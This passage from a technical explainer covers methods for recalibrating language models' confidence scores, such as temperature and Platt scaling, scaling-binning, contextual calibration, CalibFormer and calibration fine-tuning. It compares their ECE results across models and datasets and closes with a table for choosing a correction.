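$$p'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(ax+b)}}$$

The second constant lets Platt scaling move a confidence across 0.5, which temperature scaling cannot do. With $a=1$ and $b=-2.8$, for example, Platt scaling lowers a confidence of 0.9 to 0.35.

Scaling-binning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced, sorts the rescaled confidences into bins with equal numbers of answers, then replaces each value with its bin's average. Values of 0.71, 0.74 and 0.80 in one bin would all become 0.75. The output then has only as many values as there are bins, so errors at different confidence values can no longer cancel out within a bin in the ECE calculation.

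None of these methods makes a single confidence score better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC stays the same, and binning can lower it by creating ties. Tasks with three or more labels are a small exception, because temperature scaling usually acts on all the label probabilities at once. Suppose one question's probabilities are 0.60, 0.40 and 0, and another's are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. A $T$ of 0.5 raises the top values to 0.69 and 0.79, which reverses their order.

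### Recalibrating LLaMA-2-7B

Zhang and colleagues, who ran the LLaMA tests with zero to eight examples, also tried to correct the confidence of LLaMA-2-7B. They fitted each correction three ways: once on zero-shot answers, separately for each number of examples, and separately for each fixed prompt. The table gives ECE averaged over prompts with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 examples. These averages are recalculated from the paper's individual results because several of its printed averages do not match them.

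| Correction | SST-2 | CB | RTE | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.099 | 0.209 | 0.122 | 0.091 |
| Temperature, fitted on zero-shot answers | 0.087 | 0.177 | 0.120 | 0.108 |
| Temperature, fitted for each number of examples | 0.082 | 0.196 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| Temperature, fitted for each fixed prompt | 0.077 | 0.159 | 0.087 | 0.080 |
| Scaling-binning, fitted on zero-shot answers | 0.052 | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.012 |
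| Scaling-binning, fitted for each number of examples | 0.010 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.009 |
| Scaling-binning, fitted for each fixed prompt | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.097 | 0.014 |

Temperature scaling helped little, possibly because of label bias. If a prompt makes the model favour "positive", its positive answers tend to be overconfident and its negative ones underconfident, but a single temperature either raises or lowers confidence in both. The bias also changes with the examples, which may be why fitting a temperature for each fixed prompt worked best.

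Scaling-binning cut the average ECE on SST-2 from 0.099 to 0.010, but binning probably contributed little to the reduction. Averaging the values in a bin leaves the bin's mean confidence unchanged, so it can't remove an error that the whole bin shares. It lowers ECE only where errors in opposite directions cancel. The rest of the improvement may have come from using a more flexible scaling function than a single temperature.

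Some of the corrected ECEs are also surprisingly small, such as the 0.004 that scaling-binning gave with four examples on SST-2. For a perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time, chance alone would produce a larger ECE on a test set of fewer than about 3,600 answers, even if every answer had the same confidence. With ten distinct confidence values, the test set would need to be about ten times larger for the ECE to be that small. The corrected confidences may therefore have taken very few values. Giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy would also produce an ECE near zero, and Zhang and colleagues did not report AUROC or Brier scores that could rule this out.

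### Why a correction may not transfer to a new prompt

A correction is fitted to how often a model is right at each level of confidence under one prompt. Adding examples changes both the confidence and the accuracy, so that relationship may not hold under another prompt. For the earlier hypothetical model that always reports 0.9, the temperature that suits the zero-shot prompt lowers its confidence to 0.6. Accuracy is 80% with the few-shot prompt, so using the same temperature there turns overconfidence of 10 points into underconfidence of 20.

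On AGNews, the temperature that Zhang and colleagues fitted on zero-shot answers raised ECE for every few-shot prompt, for example from 0.121 to 0.160 with three examples. Scaling-binning fitted on zero-shot answers raised ECE less, from 0.049 to 0.057 on SST-2 with eight examples, but fitting it on eight-example prompts lowered ECE to 0.008. Anyone who changes the examples, their number or the model should therefore fit the correction again.

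### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues use to cancel label bias, needs no labelled answers beyond those in the prompt. It divides each label's probability for a real question by its probability for a meaningless input such as "N/A", written $p_{\text{cf}}$ ("cf" stands for content-free):

$$q=\operatorname{softmax}(Wp),\qquad W=\operatorname{diag}(p_{\text{cf}})^{-1}$$

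The softmax function turns the resulting ratios into probabilities that add up to 1. In a film-review example from Zhao and colleagues, the model rated "N/A" 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative. If it rates a real review 58% positive and 42% negative, the ratios are 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to "negative". In practice, Zhao and colleagues average the probabilities from three meaningless inputs, including an empty string.

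The method was designed to raise accuracy, which depends only on the order of the ratios. Calibration also depends on their size, and the softmax can make confidence too low. For example, a review rated 98% positive has ratios of 1.59 and 0.05. The softmax turns these into a confidence of 0.82, whereas dividing each ratio by their total would give 0.97. Even with no bias, the softmax cannot give a confidence above 0.88 for two labels or 0.95 for four.

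Abbas and colleagues measured how the method affects ECE in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and compared it with their own linear correction fitted on labelled data.

| Dataset | Labels | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Fitted linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 0.059 | 0.197 | 0.046 |
| RTE | 2 | 0.047 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| AGNews | 4 | 0.286 | 0.069 | 0.058 |
| SST-5 | 5 | 0.225 | 0.093 | 0.097 |
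| TREC | 6 | 0.293 | 0.111 | 0.161 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 0.271 | 0.228 | 0.050 |

Contextual calibration lowered ECE on four datasets and raised it on the two that have only two labels. The limit on confidence would explain this pattern if Abbas and colleagues used the softmax values, but those two datasets also had the lowest ECEs before calibration. Higher accuracy may explain some of the improvement on the other four.

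Later methods estimate the bias differently. Domain-context calibration, from *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023), replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's texts. Batch calibration, as *TriCalRAG* (2026) describes it, estimates the bias from the average prediction over a batch of unlabelled questions. If most reviews in the batch really are positive, this could remove useful information along with the bias.

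Another method, in-context calibration, estimates label bias by having the model predict each example in the prompt from the others. When Dhar and colleagues tested it on Phi-4-mini with randomly chosen examples, average smooth ECE rose from 0.257 to 0.278 and accuracy fell from 59.0% to 56.2%. Correcting label bias can therefore worsen calibration, so calibration still needs to be checked afterward.

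### Using the prompt's examples twice

In their October 2026 paper, which also compared random and similar examples, Dhar and colleagues used the same examples for both prompting and recalibration. A language model reads from left to right, so its prediction for the fifth example can depend on the first four but not on the fifth example's answer. Comparing these predictions with the given answers therefore provides a small test of the model's calibration.

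Their method, CalibFormer, works in four steps:

1. At each example, record the model's two highest label probabilities.
2. Add three facts about the example before it: whether the model's prediction was right, the probability it gave to the right label, and the squared error of that probability.
3. Feed this sequence to a small neural network with 0.61 million parameters, which estimates the chance that the model's answer to the new question is right.
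4. Find the temperature that gives the model's chosen label exactly that probability. The answer itself does not change.

Dhar and colleagues trained the network on three language models and ten classification tasks, then tested it without retraining on four other models and eight other tasks. The table gives average smooth ECE. The "temperature" columns give results for a simpler method, which fits a separate temperature for each question to the same predictions along the prompt.

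| Model | Random examples: uncorrected | Random: temperature | Random: CalibFormer | Similar examples: uncorrected | Similar: temperature | Similar: CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 | 0.183 | 0.084 | 0.061 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.049 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.076 | 0.055 | 0.180 | 0.070 | 0.052 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (four tasks) | 0.122 | 0.082 | 0.045 | 0.102 | 0.080 | 0.040 |

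CalibFormer had the lowest average error in every case, and it removed most of the difference in error between random and similar examples. Similar examples are still worth using for accuracy. Phi-4-mini averaged 69.8% accuracy with them and 59.0% with random ones.

The Brier scores are more informative, because accuracy is the same before and after these corrections. CalibFormer improved the average Brier score of all four models, but for Qwen3.5-9B with random examples the gain was small, from 0.308 to 0.298. The simpler temperature method worsened that score to 0.321, although it lowered smooth ECE. A temperature fitted to so few predictions is noisy, and using a different temperature for each question can disrupt the ranking of answers by confidence.

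Much simpler calibrators did nearly as well. In a separate test, smooth ECE averaged over the three open models was 0.181 without correction, 0.054 with CalibFormer and 0.057 with logistic regression on a summary of the same information. Most of the benefit seems to come from checking the model's predictions on the prompt's examples, rather than from CalibFormer's neural network.

CalibFormer sometimes made a well-calibrated model's calibration slightly worse. On a task of detecting counterfactual statements in product reviews, Qwen3.5-9B's calibration error rose from 0.043 to 0.063 when the prompt used similar examples. The method works only for classification, and it needs label probabilities at every example. Many closed models return probabilities only for the text they generate, so for these models a prompt with *k* examples takes *k* extra calls.

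### Recalibration for narrow topics

A correction fitted on a broad set of questions can leave large errors on particular topics, just as a low overall ECE can hide overconfidence about rare subjects. Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, found this in LLaMA-65B, whose ECE on MMLU as a whole was lower than its ECE on most of the 57 subjects. (This is a different group from the one that compared few-shot prompting with fine-tuning.)

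"Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models" trains a second model, based on LLaMA-7B, to read 20 questions from a topic, without their answers, and predict how reliable the main model's confidence would be on that topic. "Few-shot" in the title refers to these questions, not to solved examples in the main model's prompt. The second model was trained on 20,000 artificial topics made by mixing labelled subjects, such as 80% algebra and 20% virology.

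The second model predicts the accuracy of all answers above each of ten confidence levels. Subtraction then gives the accuracy between levels. Suppose 100 answers have confidence above 0.8 and a predicted accuracy of 85%, and 60 of them have confidence above 0.9 and a predicted accuracy of 95%. That makes 85 right answers among the 100 and 57 among the 60. Subtracting leaves 28 right answers among the 40 with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, so their corrected confidence is 0.70.

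| ECE | PaLM 2 on XNLI | PaLM 2 on MMLU | LLaMA-65B on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.059 | 0.063 | 0.109 |
| Temperature fitted on 20 labelled questions from the topic | 0.094 | 0.079 | 0.120 |
| Temperature fitted on all topics | 0.057 | 0.063 | 0.099 |
| Few-shot recalibration | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.074 |

Few-shot recalibration did best on average, but the gain for PaLM 2 on MMLU was modest, and leaving the confidence uncorrected was better for 38% of the topics. The method also needs a large set of labelled examples divided by subject. In principle someone could use it for rare entities, but Li and colleagues did not test that.

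Fitting a temperature on 20 labelled questions made calibration worse in all three cases, whereas Dhar and colleagues lowered ECE with fewer questions. Differences in starting calibration error probably explain much of the gap between these results. If a model is right 70% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy on 20 questions is 10 percentage points. A correction that noisy can help a model with an ECE of 0.25 but will often harm one with an ECE of 0.06. The standard error falls to 4.6 points with 100 questions and 1.4 with 1,000.

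### Fine-tuning on a thousand graded answers

Rescaling is not enough when confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, argue that prompting is not enough either. They removed the options from MMLU questions, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models answer in free text, and measured confidence both as a stated percentage and as the probability of "True". Calibration was generally poor. More accurate models were no better calibrated, and their AUROC was only slightly higher, still below that of the weakest fine-tuned model.

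The fine-tuning data were answers from Llama 2 and Mistral models, with GPT-3.5 marking the answers to open-ended questions. Each model was trained to predict whether an answer was right, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Penalising changes in the model's original predictions lowered average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the prompting methods and were almost as useful as 20,000. Performance kept improving with more data, but more slowly after about 5,000 answers.

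The trained models learned more than which topics are hard. When Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong options but kept the original grades, the resulting confidence was much less informative. The skill also transferred between models. Mistral 7B ranked Llama 2 7B's answers better than Llama 2 7B ranked its own. A trained open model could therefore supply confidence for a closed one, as the small auxiliary models tested on open-ended questions do.

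Transfer to a new kind of task was less reliable. On 62 easy programming problems, fine-tuning raised AUROC for all three models tested but improved calibration for only one. Mistral 7B's ECE fell from 0.702 to 0.214, while that of its instruction-tuned version rose from 0.527 to 0.561 and that of Llama 2 7B from 0.410 to 0.464. (Llama 2 7B solved only two of the problems, so its AUROC means little.)

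The argument against prompting is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Kapoor and colleagues used few-shot prompts to get answers but not to ask for confidence, so they did not test whether adding examples to the confidence request helps. Fang and colleagues later put feedback in the prompt, and it lowered ECE only slightly, which supports the case for training. But gpt-oss-20b was already well calibrated on GSM8K without the feedback, so some newer models need no correction on some tasks.

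### Choosing a correction

The order of the work matters as much as the method:

1. Choose the prompt by accuracy and discrimination, since rescaling can repair neither.
2. Fix the prompt, including its examples and their order.
3. Measure ECE and the signed gap on labelled questions outside the prompt. If the error is no larger than chance would produce, leave the confidence alone.
4. Fit the correction on some of these questions and test it on the rest. With few questions, fit on four-fifths, test on the remaining fifth, and rotate until each fifth has served as the test.
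5. Check common and rare questions separately.

The table lists a suggested correction for each situation. The boundaries between situations are rough because a badly calibrated model needs fewer labelled questions than a nearly calibrated one.

| Labelled questions | Token probabilities available | Only text available |
|---|---|---|
| None | Renormalise over the allowed labels. Use confidence to rank answers, not as a probability. | Use stated or consistency confidence to rank answers, not as a probability. |
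| About 5 to 20 | Put them in the prompt. For classification, check the model's predictions on them and correct only a large error. | Put them in the prompt. There are too few to fit a reliable correction as well. |
| About 50 to several hundred | Keep a few for the prompt and use the rest for temperature or Platt scaling. | Do the same with stated or consistency confidence. Change values of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% first, because their log-odds are infinite. |
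| 1,000 or more | Try scaling-binning. If AUROC is low and the weights are open, fine-tune the model to predict whether its answers are right. | Try scaling-binning. If AUROC is low, train a separate open model to judge the answers. |
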